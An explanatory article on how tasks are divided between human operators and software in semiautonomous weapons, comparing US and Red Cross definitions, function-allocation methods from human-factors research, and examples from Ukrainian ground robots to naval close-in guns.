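# Dividing tasks between operator and machine in semiautonomous weapons, and the interface problem this creates

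## What is a semiautonomous weapon, and which tasks are shared?

A semiautonomous weapon performs some tasks itself but is meant to engage only targets that a person has selected. Homing missiles, many armed drones and the remotely operated gun vehicles now used in combat in Ukraine can all be semiautonomous. The operator, who runs the weapon while it is in use, may steer while software keeps the gun on its target, or software may monitor a road for two days and alert the operator when something moves. How to divide these tasks is a question for weapons policy. It is also a question for human factors, the study of how people work with machines, because the division determines what the operator has to see, understand and control.

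### One engagement, five tasks

In late 2025 a Ukrainian assault brigade sent a Droid TW 12.7, a small unmanned vehicle with a heavy machine gun, to a road in dense fog, expecting Russian troops to use the weather as cover. The vehicle moved along the roadside, scanning ahead with its cameras, while its operator sat more than a kilometre away. When a Russian armoured carrier appeared on the monitor, the operator opened fire and killed the driver, and the carrier ran into a tree. Yurii Poritskyi, chief executive of DevDroid, the Ukrainian company that makes the vehicle, gave this account in NV's *How Ukrainian ground robots fight, deliver weapons, and save lives*.

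The work falls into five tasks. Navigation is moving the weapon through its surroundings to the area where it is needed. Positioning is placing and pointing it so that it can fire on a target. Target selection is deciding which particular object or group to attack. Then come firing and, once the ammunition runs low, reloading. (An engagement, in what follows, is the use of force against a selected target, from the decision to fire until the effect or an abort.)

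The operator does most of the navigation by video link, with some help from software. The same type of vehicle held a position for 45 days in 2025, and LBC's *Ukraine deploys robotic machine gunner that held back Russian troops for weeks* reports that its software handles rugged terrain automatically. But Noone (2026), in *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine’s front line*, reports that even drones with the latest machine vision struggle to cross the churned-up ground between the lines. A Ukrainian official quoted in Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026) said it is a misconception that any aerial drone pilot can sit down and operate a ground vehicle, because the ground has far more obstacles.

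Positioning is a shared task that the operator starts and the machine finishes. The operator puts the vehicle in place and sets a sector for the gun to cover. The turret then sweeps the sector by itself, and when it detects movement or heat, it starts tracking and alerts the operator, as a Ukrainian company commander who goes by Makar explained in Ukrainska Pravda's *Robots taking the place of soldiers* (2026). In more advanced versions, software also corrects the aim for distance, wind and the target's movement.

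People still select the targets, but the person at the controls does not always do so. On the foggy road, the operator saw the carrier and chose it as the target. During the 45-day defence, according to officials quoted by Washington Technology, aerial drones detected enemy movement, and "once a threat was confirmed" the operator, some 10 kilometres away, received a signal and fired. The officials did not specify who confirmed the threat. It could have been the operator, or somebody watching the drones' video whose judgement the operator accepted.

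The operator also fires the gun. Ukrainska Pravda reports that this is to avoid friendly fire, and that the operator always knows how many rounds are left. Crews reload the gun by hand, so the operator has to plan around reloading. Every two days the vehicle left its position so that a crew more than two miles behind the front could service it and refill its ammunition. A jammed round puts the gun out of action until somebody reaches it, although engineers have begun to fit some vehicles with remote reloading.

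### Where the American definitions draw the line

Much of the public debate borrows its definitions from Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive does not bind Ukraine, but it covers remotely operated armed vehicles, so it can be used to classify the Droid.

The department defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". A supervised autonomous weapon (the department writes "operator-supervised") is an autonomous weapon designed to let the operator step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, including when the weapon has malfunctioned. It still counts as autonomous because it can start an engagement without anyone's approval. A semiautonomous weapon "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that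 an operator has selected.

Only target selection separates the last category from the other two. The department allows a semiautonomous weapon to acquire, track and identify potential targets, bring them to the operator's attention, rank those the operator has selected, time the shot and home in on the target, provided the operator still decides which targets to engage. Navigation and reloading are not part of the definition.

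Oddly, this definition can class a weapon with many automated tasks as semiautonomous and one with fewer as autonomous. A vehicle that drives itself to the front, points its own gun, finds a tank, shows it to an operator, waits for approval and then chooses when to fire is semiautonomous. A gun that is bolted to a deck and loaded by hand is autonomous if it picks its own targets.

Drawing the line at target selection makes sense because the directive exists to limit what the department terms unintended engagements, roughly the use of force against people or things that commanders and operators never meant to attack. Selection is when a person forms the intention to attack a particular target. A selection error kills the wrong people, while a steering error usually just destroys the vehicle. Homing errors can also kill the wrong people, so where to put the line is a policy choice. But the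 line may be of little use to an interface designer, because a huge variety of working arrangements fall on the same side of it.

### How specific is a specific target group?

The operator of a semiautonomous weapon can select a "specific target group" instead of picking out each target individually. The department defines this as a discrete group of potential targets, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of enemy tanks or flotilla of enemy vessels. A general class or type of target does not qualify, even one as narrow as a single model of tank. A weapon sent out with only the instruction to attack any tank of that model would be selecting its targets itself.

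A group of targets may scatter after the operator selects it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not settle whether the swarm may search the area for individual tanks presumed to have belonged to the formation. The operator selected the group, but the drones would have to judge which tanks had been in it.

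A feature that Makar described to Ukrainska Pravda raises the same difficulty for a ground weapon. The operator of a grenade-launcher turret can mark the boundaries of a wood, and if infantry is moving there the turret "will independently engage targets across that zone". The operator has then marked a place rather than a group of targets. The turret is semiautonomous if the operator sees the infantry before ordering it to fire, but it is an autonomous weapon in American terms if it fires on whatever moves inside the boundary. Makar's description fits either case, though the same article states that a human controls the firing of such AI-equipped turrets.

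The category is broad enough to include homing missiles that find their target only after launch. The department counts them as semiautonomous if crews follow procedures that maximise the chance that, when the seeker switches on, the only targets in its field of view are those the operator selected. The missile itself does not guarantee this, and if fired carelessly into crowded waters, it would select from whatever targets it found.

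Under the definitions, an autonomous weapon *can* select targets, while a semiautonomous weapon is *intended* to engage only targets an operator has selected. A weapon that is able to select targets may therefore still count as semiautonomous because its users don't let it do so. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that by some measures could carry out a whole attack alone. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that its operator must still decide whether to engage.

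These definitions may not last. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The deadline was 90 days, but no new version appears to have come out by early December.

### The Red Cross definition and the loop

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps to develop the law of war, uses a different test. Its 2021 position defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. After a person activates it, the weapon strikes when its sensor data matches a generalised "target profile". The user therefore does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike.

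The two definitions agree on easy cases. The Droid on the foggy road is not autonomous under either, and a gun that picks its own targets is autonomous under both, with or without a supervisor. They differ where the American text relies on intentions and procedures. Mines are outside the directive's scope, but the ICRC regards them as rudimentary autonomous weapons because the victim sets them off. The missile that finds its target after launch is harder to classify. Its crew has a particular ship in mind, which satisfies the Pentagon, but the attack is triggered by a match between sensor and profile, which is the mechanism that worries the ICRC. For interface design, the ICRC's test has the advantage of directing attention to what the user knows at the moment of the strike.

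Most discussion relies on neither text but on the idea of a "loop", the cycle of observing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the weapon does not attack until a person approves. With a human on the loop, it attacks unless a person stops it. With a human out of the loop, it attacks and nobody can intervene. Just Security matches the first roughly to semiautonomous weapons and the second to supervised autonomous ones, which leaves the third for unsupervised autonomous weapons.

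These labels describe only the permission to attack and omit who performs the tasks before and after it. On the foggy road, the operator watched the picture, recognised the carrier and fired. TechSpot describes an anti-drone turret for the US Marines in which AI selects, tracks and recommends the target and a person authorises each shot. Both weapons have a human in the loop, but the first operator searched for and found the target while the second received a suggestion, so they need very different displays.

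The labels also leave out human decisions outside the attack itself. Ukraine is pursuing a standard it calls "Level 4", under which most processes are automatic but an operator always makes the final decision to move, fire or detonate, according to Transatlantic Dialogue Center's *Ukraine’s ‘Future Force’ Interview Series*. The decision to move is part of navigation, which "in the loop" does not cover.

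Looser descriptions are more misleading. A spokesperson for the Ukrainian corps called the 45-day operation the country's first "fully robotic" defence of a position, although a soldier fired the gun and a crew reloaded it. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Ukrainian AI Robot Gunner Repels Russian Forces on Eastern Front* (2026) described the AI system itself as "directly" engaging enemy forces. A reader relying only on that summary would put the Droid in the wrong legal category.

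### The vocabulary of shared work

In human-factors research, the interface is the set of displays, controls, alerts and procedures through which the operator and the weapon exchange information and instructions. The Droid's interface includes the video picture, the gun controls, the ammunition count, the motion alert and the drill for responding to it.

A mode is a setting that determines which tasks the machine performs by itself. Poritskyi described two modes in Militarnyi's *Ukrainian DevDroid Deploys AI-Driven Target Detection for UGV Platforms*. In one, the operator gets an alert when any object moves. In the other, the software looks specifically for people. The second mode moves part of the work of recognition from the operator to the machine. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence also mentions "display modes" for the thermal camera, but these are not modes in this sense because they change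 the picture, not the division of tasks.

A handover is the transfer of a task between operator and machine while the weapon is in use, as when the turret stops sweeping and alerts the operator. Some handovers are deliberate, and others happen because a radio link has failed.

Situation awareness is the operator's understanding of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. NV notes that a Droid's operator need not watch continuously, because the system raises the alarm. This spares the operator days of watching an empty road, but an operator who has not been watching must work out within seconds of the alarm what moved, whose side it is on and where it is heading.

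Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. An operator shows this bias by firing because the software has marked a shape as a person, without looking at the shape, or by taking the absence of an alert as proof that the road is empty.

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for an automated process, watches it and intervenes when needed. According to Ukrainska Pravda, automatic detection and tracking let one operator cover three or four sectors at once from a shelter. That operator mostly supervises and only briefly acts as a gunner, and the same interface must support both tasks.

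### The claim to be tested

If each of the five tasks can be assigned to either the operator or the machine, there are 2⁵, or 32, ways to divide them, one of which is full autonomy. If tasks can also be shared, there are 3⁵, or 243. Most of these arrangements would be pointless and no one will build them, but the count gives an idea of how much an interface may have to make clear. The directive requires the interface to indicate clearly which actions belong to the operator and which to the system, and that division can change during a mission when the weapon switches modes or a task is handed over.

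This division of tasks is the basis for the claim that an interface is harder to design for a semiautonomous weapon than for a fully autonomous one. The contrast is clearest with an unsupervised autonomous weapon, whose users give instructions before activation and have no part afterwards. It is less clear with a supervised autonomous weapon, because the operator, whose only task is to stop the weapon, must still understand the situation well enough to know when.

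## How do designers decide who does what?

Designers use methods of task allocation, which the research literature calls "function allocation", rather than going through 243 divisions of work one at a time. The best-known methods date from 1951, 1978, 2000 and 2014, and came mostly from work on other machines, including air traffic control systems, undersea vehicles and rescue robots.

### Fitts's list

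In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air navigation and traffic control for the US National Research Council. One chapter contained 11 statements comparing the abilities of people and machines. People were better than the machines of the day at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from a large long-term memory, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly and applying force precisely, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively, and doing many things at once.

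To use the Fitts list, a designer breaks the job into functions, gives the machine those it does better than a person, and leaves the rest to the operator. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) distinguishes this literal reading from what Fitts and his nine co-authors intended. In their 1951 report, they warned that nobody could foresee what future machines would do, and noted that cost, training and the upkeep of skills might matter too. They also doubted that a person could monitor a complex machine and take over when it broke down. They wrote that to decide well in an emergency, the operator must have understood the traffic picture for a short time beforehand.

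The list itself includes none of this, so a designer who follows it literally can give the operator the job the report warned about, watching a machine and stepping in when it fails. Fitts wrote in 1962 that the effort to make a list had been "trivial and somewhat misleading".

De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a theory of which functions people automate, not as a guide to engineering decisions. The theory does fairly well, since engineers have mostly automated routine work and left diagnosis and planning to people, as it predicts. But it does not show whether those engineers chose well, which a weapon designer needs to know when dividing tasks.

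Practitioners kept using the list as a guide anyway. A 1997 review that de Winter and Dodou cite found that the list and its variants were the most widely used allocation technique. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, explains that the list appeals to engineers because they learn to make systems predictable by removing variability, and it gives them a reason (possibly a bad one) to replace people, the most variable part.

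### Ten levels of automation

Fitts's list has only two answers, person or machine. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied undersea vehicles that people worked from a distance with the help of a computer, and proposed a scale with eight steps between the extremes. In the version that Cummings prints, the levels are roughly these:

1. The computer gives no help.
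2. It offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one option.
5. It carries out that option if the operator approves.
6. It gives the operator a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then informs the operator.
8. It acts, and informs the operator only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the operator only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and ignores the operator.

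Designers choose a level of automation for each decision the operator or machine must make, then check for the problems that too much or too little automation would cause. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan list the usual ones in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*. If the level is too high, operators lose their skills and situation awareness, and they need time to diagnose a failure before they can take over. If it is too low, operators get bored, routine work overloads them, and their performance becomes inconsistent.

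For target selection, the American line between semiautonomous and supervised autonomous weapons falls between levels 5 and 6. As Cummings and colleagues describe it, the Patriot air-defence missile has a mode on each side of this line. Levels 2 to 5 are all semiautonomous, so the scale distinguishes between arrangements that are all called "in the loop".

Like the loop labels, though, the scale mostly measures who has authority over a decision and covers much less of the work leading up to it.

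### A level for each stage

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Each stage has its own level of automation.

The Droid's two detection modes show why it helps to rate the four stages separately. The operator decides whether to fire in both modes, so a single scale for the decision would rate them the same. With separate ratings, the mode that looks specifically for people has a higher level for analysis and the same level for the decision.

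The procedure is iterative. The designer sets a provisional level of automation for each stage, then considers how it would affect the operator's workload, situation awareness and skills, and whether it would make the operator complacent. If the effects are bad, the designer changes the levels. The designer then considers how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong decision or action would do, and adjusts the levels again. An unreliable classifier might be tolerable in navigation, where a mistake strands the vehicle, but not in target selection.

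Cook and Smallman (2013), in *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, tried an extended version of the model on unmanned vehicles. They interviewed 27 experts in four groups. The first six experts corrected a matrix of the roles and tasks involved in running a mission. Thirteen others, from a commercial provider of unmanned aircraft, then used the matrix to describe how people and automation divided each task at the time and how they should divide it in future. Later interviews covered the information that people and automation would have to exchange for a subset of detection tasks. The model gave engineers and operators a common form for stating their views, but those views could still be wrong because the experts were estimating what automation that did not yet exist would be able to do.

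It is also unclear whether operators work in stages at all. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with another researcher, Kaber, that stage models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. This would explain why the models' predictions often fail to match what people observe in real control rooms and vehicles. For example, a driver steering round a crater may start deciding what to do before they have finished analysing the situation.

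Cummings prefers to sort tasks by the kind of thinking they require. Skill-based tasks are practised responses, such as holding an aircraft level. Rule-based tasks involve recognising a situation and applying the right procedure. Knowledge-based tasks require a plan when no procedure fits, and people gain expertise by making such plans under very different conditions. Computers suit skill-based tasks and much of the rule-based work if uncertainty is low and the sensors are reliable. As uncertainty grows, people should do more of the work.

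Some of her 2014 examples are out of date, particularly those about computer vision, but her proviso about sensors still holds. In the Air France 447 crash of 2009, ice made the aircraft's sensors give false readings, and the pilots lacked the experience to cope. Uncertainty had turned a skill-based task into a knowledge-based one. The operator of a gun that tracks vehicles well on a clear day could face the same change in fog.

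### Two objections to dividing the work item by item

In 1963 Nehemiah Jordan accepted the facts in lists like Fitts's but objected to comparing people with machines. To make the comparison, the designer has to describe the task in terms that fit both, which in practice are an engineer's terms. But once engineers can describe a task that exactly, they can generally build a machine to do it better, so the comparison keeps leading designers to replace the person. Jordan thought that people and machines complement each other, because people are flexible but inconsistent, while the machines of 1963 were consistent but inflexible.

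De Winter and Dodou reply that the list includes human abilities that nobody could describe mechanically, such as inductive reasoning. This reply is weaker now, because machine learning is a form of inductive reasoning, as their article acknowledges, and software that picks people out of a thermal image does some of the pattern perception that the list reserved for humans. Jordan was right about where the comparison leads, because as machines acquire more of the abilities in the human column, a literal reader of the list has less reason to keep an operator.

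It is harder to say what designers should do instead. De Winter and Dodou complain that designers get no explicit answer from theories of complementarity about whether to automate a given function, and that the theories are hard to test. The complaint seems fair, because people and machines complement each other in many arrangements, including bad ones.

Dekker and Woods (2002) raised a different objection in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at"). Allocation methods treat automation as a substitution, in which the machine takes over a task from the operator and everything else stays the same. Dekker and Woods argue that automation changes the human work that remains and forces people to adapt their skills and routines.

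The Droid's motion alarm, for example, is supposed to take a task away from the operator, but it adds the work of interpreting the alarm and its silence, which a soldier who simply watched the road did not have to do. Dekker and Woods conclude that designers should stop asking who does what and ask "How do we make them get along together?"

Few would dispute the first half of this argument. Parasuraman and colleagues had written two years earlier that automation changes human activity as well as replacing it, and the 1951 report warned that pilots who relied on the autopilot could lose their skill in manual control. The recommendation is more doubtful. Lintern, whom de Winter and Dodou also cite, argued that nobody who wants to work with engineers can seriously give up on allocation. A designer who never asks whether the operator or the machine should fire the gun will still have decided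 it by the time the gun is built. Dekker and Woods give good reason to treat that decision as provisional and then look for the new work it creates.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025) continues this criticism, tracing it back to the name Fitts gave his field, "human engineering". It argues that the field aimed from the start to make people perform more reliably, like the machines beside them.

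### Coactive design

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) sets out a procedure for "getting along together". It begins with interdependence, meaning what each party needs from the other to do the joint work. Some needs are hard, such as a robot's need for help with a load it cannot lift alone. Others are soft, such as a warning from a partner that makes success more likely even though the robot could manage alone. Meeting one need can also create another. For example, a guide dog makes up for its owner's lack of sight, but the owner then needs a way to control where the dog leads.

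The designer breaks the work into tasks, lists the abilities each requires, and considers different teams, each with one performer and one or more supporters. The designer then rates performers and supporters by colour. A green performer can do the task alone, a yellow one is not fully reliable, an orange one has some ability but not enough, and a red one has none. A red supporter cannot help, an orange one's help is necessary, a yellow one would improve reliability, and a green one would improve efficiency. Joint work could prevent failures where both performer and supporter are yellow.

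Each relationship that the designer decides to support then produces requirements of three kinds:

- **Observability:** each party can perceive the relevant facts about the other's condition, the task and the surroundings.
- **Predictability:** each party acts regularly enough for the other to rely on it when planning.
- **Directability:** each party can influence what the other does, through orders, advice or warnings.

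Johnson and colleagues illustrate observability, predictability and directability with a robot from earlier work by Fong. The robot could steer round obstacles but could not always tell whether it was able to drive over one. The operator therefore had to see the obstacle (observability), count on the robot to request help before proceeding (predictability), and be able to change its behaviour with the answer (directability). Fong met all three requirements with a handheld screen that showed a picture and a yes-or-no question. If no answer came in time, the robot decided for itself. That fallback is sensible when the obstacle is a rock, but a weapon that decided for itself whether to attack a possible target when the operator did not answer would no longer be semiautonomous.

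The best evidence for the method comes from a 2013 contest held by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Twenty-six teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot, with a network delay of at least half a second. Johnson's team came first with 52 points, and the runner-up had 39.

One task was to pick up a hose, attach it to a spigot and turn a valve. The team first used a fixed script for the grasping and lifting, but it kept failing because the robot could not check its own grasp. They then let the operator preview, change, repeat or skip each step. In the five hose runs the operator used 50 scripts. Half ran without intervention, and the operator recovered from all eight that failed. The operator could also move the robot's arm joint by joint. This accounted for only about 1% of arm commands, but the team thought three runs would have failed without it. A designer who judged controls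 by how often people used them might well have removed this one.

The contest could not separate the effect of the method from the skill of the people using it. The robot also had up to 30 minutes for each attempt and faced no enemy. Coactive design allows for checking and correcting, but the operator of a gun may have only seconds to do either.

### Changing the division during a mission

A designer can fix the division for good, let the operator change it, or let the machine change it.

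With a fixed allocation, the operator always knows who does each task, but whether the operator or the machine does it better may change with the weather, the ground or the operator's workload. Letting the operator change the allocation deals with this. The Droid's selectable detection modes are a simple example. But choosing a mode takes attention, and the need to change is likely to arise when the operator has little to spare.

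In adaptive automation, the machine itself changes who does what. Cummings and colleagues describe four possible triggers: an event in the mission, a drop in the operator's performance, a model that predicts such a drop, and bodily signs of strain. To illustrate the first, they describe an operator with several drones on a bombing mission. Cruising is easy and the approach to the target is demanding, so the automation could take on more work just before the approach. However, the designers would have to foresee every such event, and operators differ in how much they can handle. Bodily signs would in theory let the automation adjust to each operator, but when Cummings and colleagues wrote, the readings were too noisy and varied too much between people for use in the field. They also cite studies in which adaptive automation improved performance and reduced workload.

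Adaptive control raises a further difficulty in weapons. If the software moved target selection from level 5 to level 6 whenever the operator became overloaded, the weapon would stop waiting for approval when the operator was least able to veto its choice of target. Adaptive control of navigation does not carry this risk, so a designer could allow it there and keep the allocation of target selection fixed.

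Recent research on human-machine teams continues in this direction, although some older ideas persist. *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) concerns groups of people and autonomous agents. It draws on a 2019 review by Roth and colleagues, who treated allocation as a search among alternatives with different advantages and drawbacks, and it adds trust, job design and the division of work among people to that search. The division of work among people is easy to overlook. In the 45-day defence described earlier, someone else confirmed each threat before the operator fired, and a method that considers only one person and one machine cannot account for that role.

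*AI-Driven Human-Autonomy Teaming in Tactical Operations* (Hagos, El Alami and Rawat, 2024) reviews research published up to May 2024. In its framework, people run the overall mission and make the high-level decisions, while autonomous systems carry out assigned tasks such as reconnaissance and navigation. People contribute adaptability, intuition and creativity, and machines contribute computing power and precision. This division is very close to Fitts' list, although the machines are newer. *Fitts' List Revisited* (Mol, Prendergast and colleagues, 2025) uses the list explicitly, as the starting point for an empirical study of how a person and a robot should divide a physical task.

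### One vehicle, three methods

The example in this section is an invented tracked vehicle with a gun, run by one operator several kilometres away. It can follow a route over easy ground but misjudges some obstacles. It can keep the gun pointed at an object that the operator has marked. Its software detects people and vehicles but cannot reliably identify which side they are on, and a crew has to load the gun by hand. Different abilities would change some of the answers below.

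A designer who applies Fitts's list literally gives each task to either the operator or the machine, whichever is better at it. The operator would drive, because broken ground calls for improvisation, and would select targets, because that takes judgement. The machine would point the gun, which requires speed and precision, and fire it, which is a fast response to a signal. The machine would also reload, because reloading is repetitive, but this vehicle has no mechanism for it. The list compares general abilities, so the designer has to check separately whether a machine that can do the task has been built.

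With the four-stage model, the designer sets a level of automation for each stage of a task. For target selection, information gathering is highly automated, with the software scanning constantly. Analysis is moderately automated, with the software marking movement and possible people. The decision stays at level 1, where the software makes no recommendation, because a mistake could kill the wrong person and a tired operator might accept a recommendation without looking. The action, keeping the chosen target in view, can be fully automatic.

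A designer using the coactive method asks what the people and machines need from each other. For target selection, the operator needs to see the evidence behind an alert, know what the software tends to miss, and be able to send the camera back for another look. For reloading, the crew needs to be sure that the gun cannot fire while they are standing next to it. The other two methods would not lead a designer directly to that requirement, because it concerns the relationship between the crew, the operator and the vehicle.

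| Task | Fitts's list, read literally | Four-stage model | Coactive design | Why they differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Operator | Software proposes a route and drives it once the operator approves | Vehicle drives, and stops for the operator's view on doubtful obstacles | The list allows one winner; the stages put the operator at the decision, and coactive design at the point where the software is unreliable |
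| Positioning | Machine | Operator chooses the place and sector; software points the gun | Same split, but the operator also marks friendly troops and sees where the gun can reach | The list covers pointing and overlooks the choice of place |
| Target selection | Operator | Software searches and marks; operator chooses without a recommendation | Operator chooses, with evidence from the software and other observers | All three leave the choice to a person, for different reasons |
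| Firing | Machine | Operator gives the order; software corrects the aim and releases the shot | Same split, but the software can warn of a change and the operator can cancel | The list treats firing as a movement; the other methods separate the order from the movement |
| Reloading | Machine | Software counts rounds and suggests when to withdraw; operator decides; crew loads | Crew loads, after vehicle and operator both confirm that the gun is safe | The list ignores what exists; only coactive design starts from the crew's needs |

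The disagreement about firing is the most serious because a child may run into the road between the selection of a target and the shot. If a method treats firing as a quick response, the machine completes it. The other two methods keep a human decision close to the shot, and coactive design adds a way to reverse that decision. They also divide the work more finely, so the interface must show more boundaries between the operator's tasks and the machine's.

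The agreement about target selection depends on the operator being better than the software at telling soldiers from civilians and friends from enemies. If the software became better, a designer who read the list literally would have to give target selection to the machine. A designer using the four-stage model would have a reason to automate the decision further, but would have to weigh that against the harm from the remaining errors. In the coactive table, the machine would be rated green as a performer, though the operator might still be useful as a supporter. None of the methods requires a person to select the target, so a designer who wants the weapon to stay semiautonomous has to set that requirement before comparing the operator with the machine.

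## How do weapons in service divide the tasks?

Militaries were dividing tasks between people and weapons before Fitts wrote his list. In the Second World War, German submarine crews found an enemy ship, aimed a Wren torpedo at it and launched. The torpedo ran straight for 400 metres, then steered towards the noise of the ship's propeller. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) counts the Wren as the first guided munition, meaning a projectile that corrects its course after launch.

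The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's survey *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017) covers 381 military systems. Of the 336 that could move, 277 could do some of their own steering. Only 154 systems had any automation in targeting. Of those, 50 left the decision to attack to a person, 49 could attack without an operator's direct involvement, and the rest were unarmed or hard to classify. The survey leaves out most missiles and is nine years old, so it is a better guide to established weapons than to the newest drones.

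### Navigation

People program a cruise missile's route before launch, and the missile follows it, often by comparing the ground beneath it with a stored map. The flight can take several hours, so whoever approves the strike has to judge from the location what is likely to be there when the missile arrives. The Block IV version of the American Tomahawk has a radio link that lets an operator send it to a different target in flight. The link gives people more control, but somebody now has to watch for reasons to redirect the missile.

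Drone operators share navigation with the aircraft throughout the flight. Most of the self-navigating systems that SIPRI examined followed waypoints, which are coordinates that the operator enters. The Triton, an American surveillance drone, can plan its own route, but people still set its speed, altitude and objective. Many drones also take off and land automatically, and one study found fewer accidents when they did. Operators generally combine these functions with remote control, steering in some phases and letting the aircraft fly itself in others. If the radio link fails, the aircraft may return to base by itself. The operator can't communicate with it then, so they need to know beforehand what it will do.

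Engineers automated movement on the ground later than in the air or at sea because it is harder. There is little to hit in the air or on the open sea, so a list of coordinates and a simple way of avoiding collisions may be enough for a long journey. A ground vehicle has to know where it is and also find a path through varied terrain and many kinds of obstacles, including people and other vehicles that move unpredictably. It also has to know its position more precisely, because an error of ten metres that is usually harmless to an aircraft can put a ground vehicle in a ditch.

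In 2017, self-driving ground vehicles relied heavily on maps made in advance. This limited them to familiar places that changed little, such as a base perimeter or a supply route. A battlefield changes constantly, and in 2026 machine vision still worked poorly on the churned-up ground between the lines in Ukraine.

Apart from missiles, the self-navigating systems in SIPRI's survey were meant to navigate alone only where nobody was trying to stop them, partly because most relied on satellite signals, which an enemy can jam. A military that fires a missile accepts losing it, but it usually wants a vehicle back.

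### Positioning, and the cost of a quarter of a second

A remote weapon station is a gun mount that a soldier operates from a screen, often from inside the vehicle that carries it. The US Army's version, CROWS, has a daytime camera, a thermal camera and a laser rangefinder. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Killer Robots*, which describes work from about 2013, reports that the army had fitted it to more than 20 kinds of vehicle, from the Humvee to the Abrams tank.

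The driver, the gunner and the mount all contribute to positioning the gun. The driver puts the vehicle where the gun can reach the target. The gunner chooses where to point, using a joystick and an aiming mark on the screen. The stabilised mount compensates for the vehicle's movement so that the gunner can find and aim at a target on the move. Fire-control software helps the first burst to hit. Some newer turrets, like the Droid's, also track moving objects.

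Stabilisation relieves the gunner of a difficult manual task, but the steady picture can hide how much the vehicle is moving, so the gunner and driver still have to talk to each other. If one operator controls both the vehicle and the gun from several kilometres away, nobody is on board to notice that the vehicle is sliding down a bank.

Distance also adds delay. Robert Testa, who led the army's technical work on remote weapons, told Mobility Engineering Technology that his team wanted the picture to reach the operator within 250 milliseconds, about the point at which people begin to notice a lag. In that time, a machine gun firing ten rounds a second fires two or three rounds, and a vehicle travelling at 50 kilometres an hour moves about 3.5 metres. An operator who aims at the vehicle on the screen is therefore aiming at where it used to be. The command to fire then takes more time to travel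 back to the gun.

Operators can learn to aim ahead of a target if the delay is constant, but a variable delay is much harder to allow for. Alternatively, the operator can mark the target and software at the gun can follow it, so that small corrections do not have to cross the radio link. The operator's job then changes from aiming to checking, on a delayed picture, that the gun is still following the right object.

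Testa contrasted his guns with armed drones, whose operators work over satellite links with a fairly large delay. Drone operators can tolerate the delay because they launch a single missile that guides itself to the target, whereas a machine gun fires unguided bullets in cluttered surroundings. The missile takes over the last part of the positioning, but it doesn't help an operator see who has just walked up to the target.

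### Target selection and firing

In modern air combat, a pilot may select a target without ever seeing it. Scharre and Horowitz describe an attack beyond visual range, in which a computer identifies potential targets, mostly from radar, and passes the information to the pilot. The pilot has no image of the other aircraft, and decides whether to launch a homing missile by considering the aircraft's altitude, its speed, any signal identifying it as friendly and the general situation. In their example, the missile cannot be recalled after launch.

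Some of these missiles have a specific target before launch. Others find theirs only after launch, so the pilot must aim them to keep other aircraft out of the seeker's view. Judging the target and pointing the weapon would be separate jobs under Fitts's list, but here a pointing mistake can lead the missile to select the wrong target.

The Phalanx, a gun that defends ships at short range, leaves much more to the machine. For each object its radar detects, the control system checks whether the object is approaching, whether its predicted path would hit the ship, and how fast it is moving. The system engages only objects that are heading for the ship at a speed between two limits. The crew can adjust those limits and decides when to switch the gun on, but does not have to pick out individual missiles.

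Like Patriot, air-defence systems such as Aegis can generally either wait for an operator's approval or fire unless an operator objects. SIPRI assumes that short-range guns like the Phalanx normally run in the second mode because they are the last line of defence. Such guns rarely have equipment that recognises friendly aircraft, so a friendly aircraft flying straight at the ship within the gun's speed limits could meet all its criteria for a target. The crew therefore need to know what is in the sky before they let the gun fire without approval.

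Supervision may not achieve much at this speed. Scharre and Horowitz concede that people may be unable to stop a wrong engagement in time, though they can prevent the next one. They also point out that the crew are next to the weapon and can physically disable it if the software fails. The operator of a distant vehicle cannot physically disable it.

The SGR-A1 was a sentry gun that Samsung developed to guard South Korea's border with North Korea. According to SIPRI, it monitored an area and alerted an operator when it detected a person. The operator then took control, issued a warning through the gun's audio equipment, watched the reaction on video and decided whether to fire. Each gun needed at least two people, an operator and a commander. The software could reportedly recognise raised arms as a gesture of surrender, but could not distinguish a soldier from a civilian.

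Other accounts describe the gun as more autonomous. Scharre and Horowitz found some sources that described a supervised mode in which it could attack by itself, and others that said a person had to authorise every shot. A 2008 study from California Polytechnic State University described a fully automatic mode, but a spokesperson for the manufacturer said in 2010 that the robots could not fire automatically at what they detected. Accounts also differ on where the gun served. It is often described as a guard for the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas, but SIPRI says the army never deployed it there because the 1953 armistice forbids weapons in the zone. The gun had been retired by 2017, so these disagreements may never be settled.

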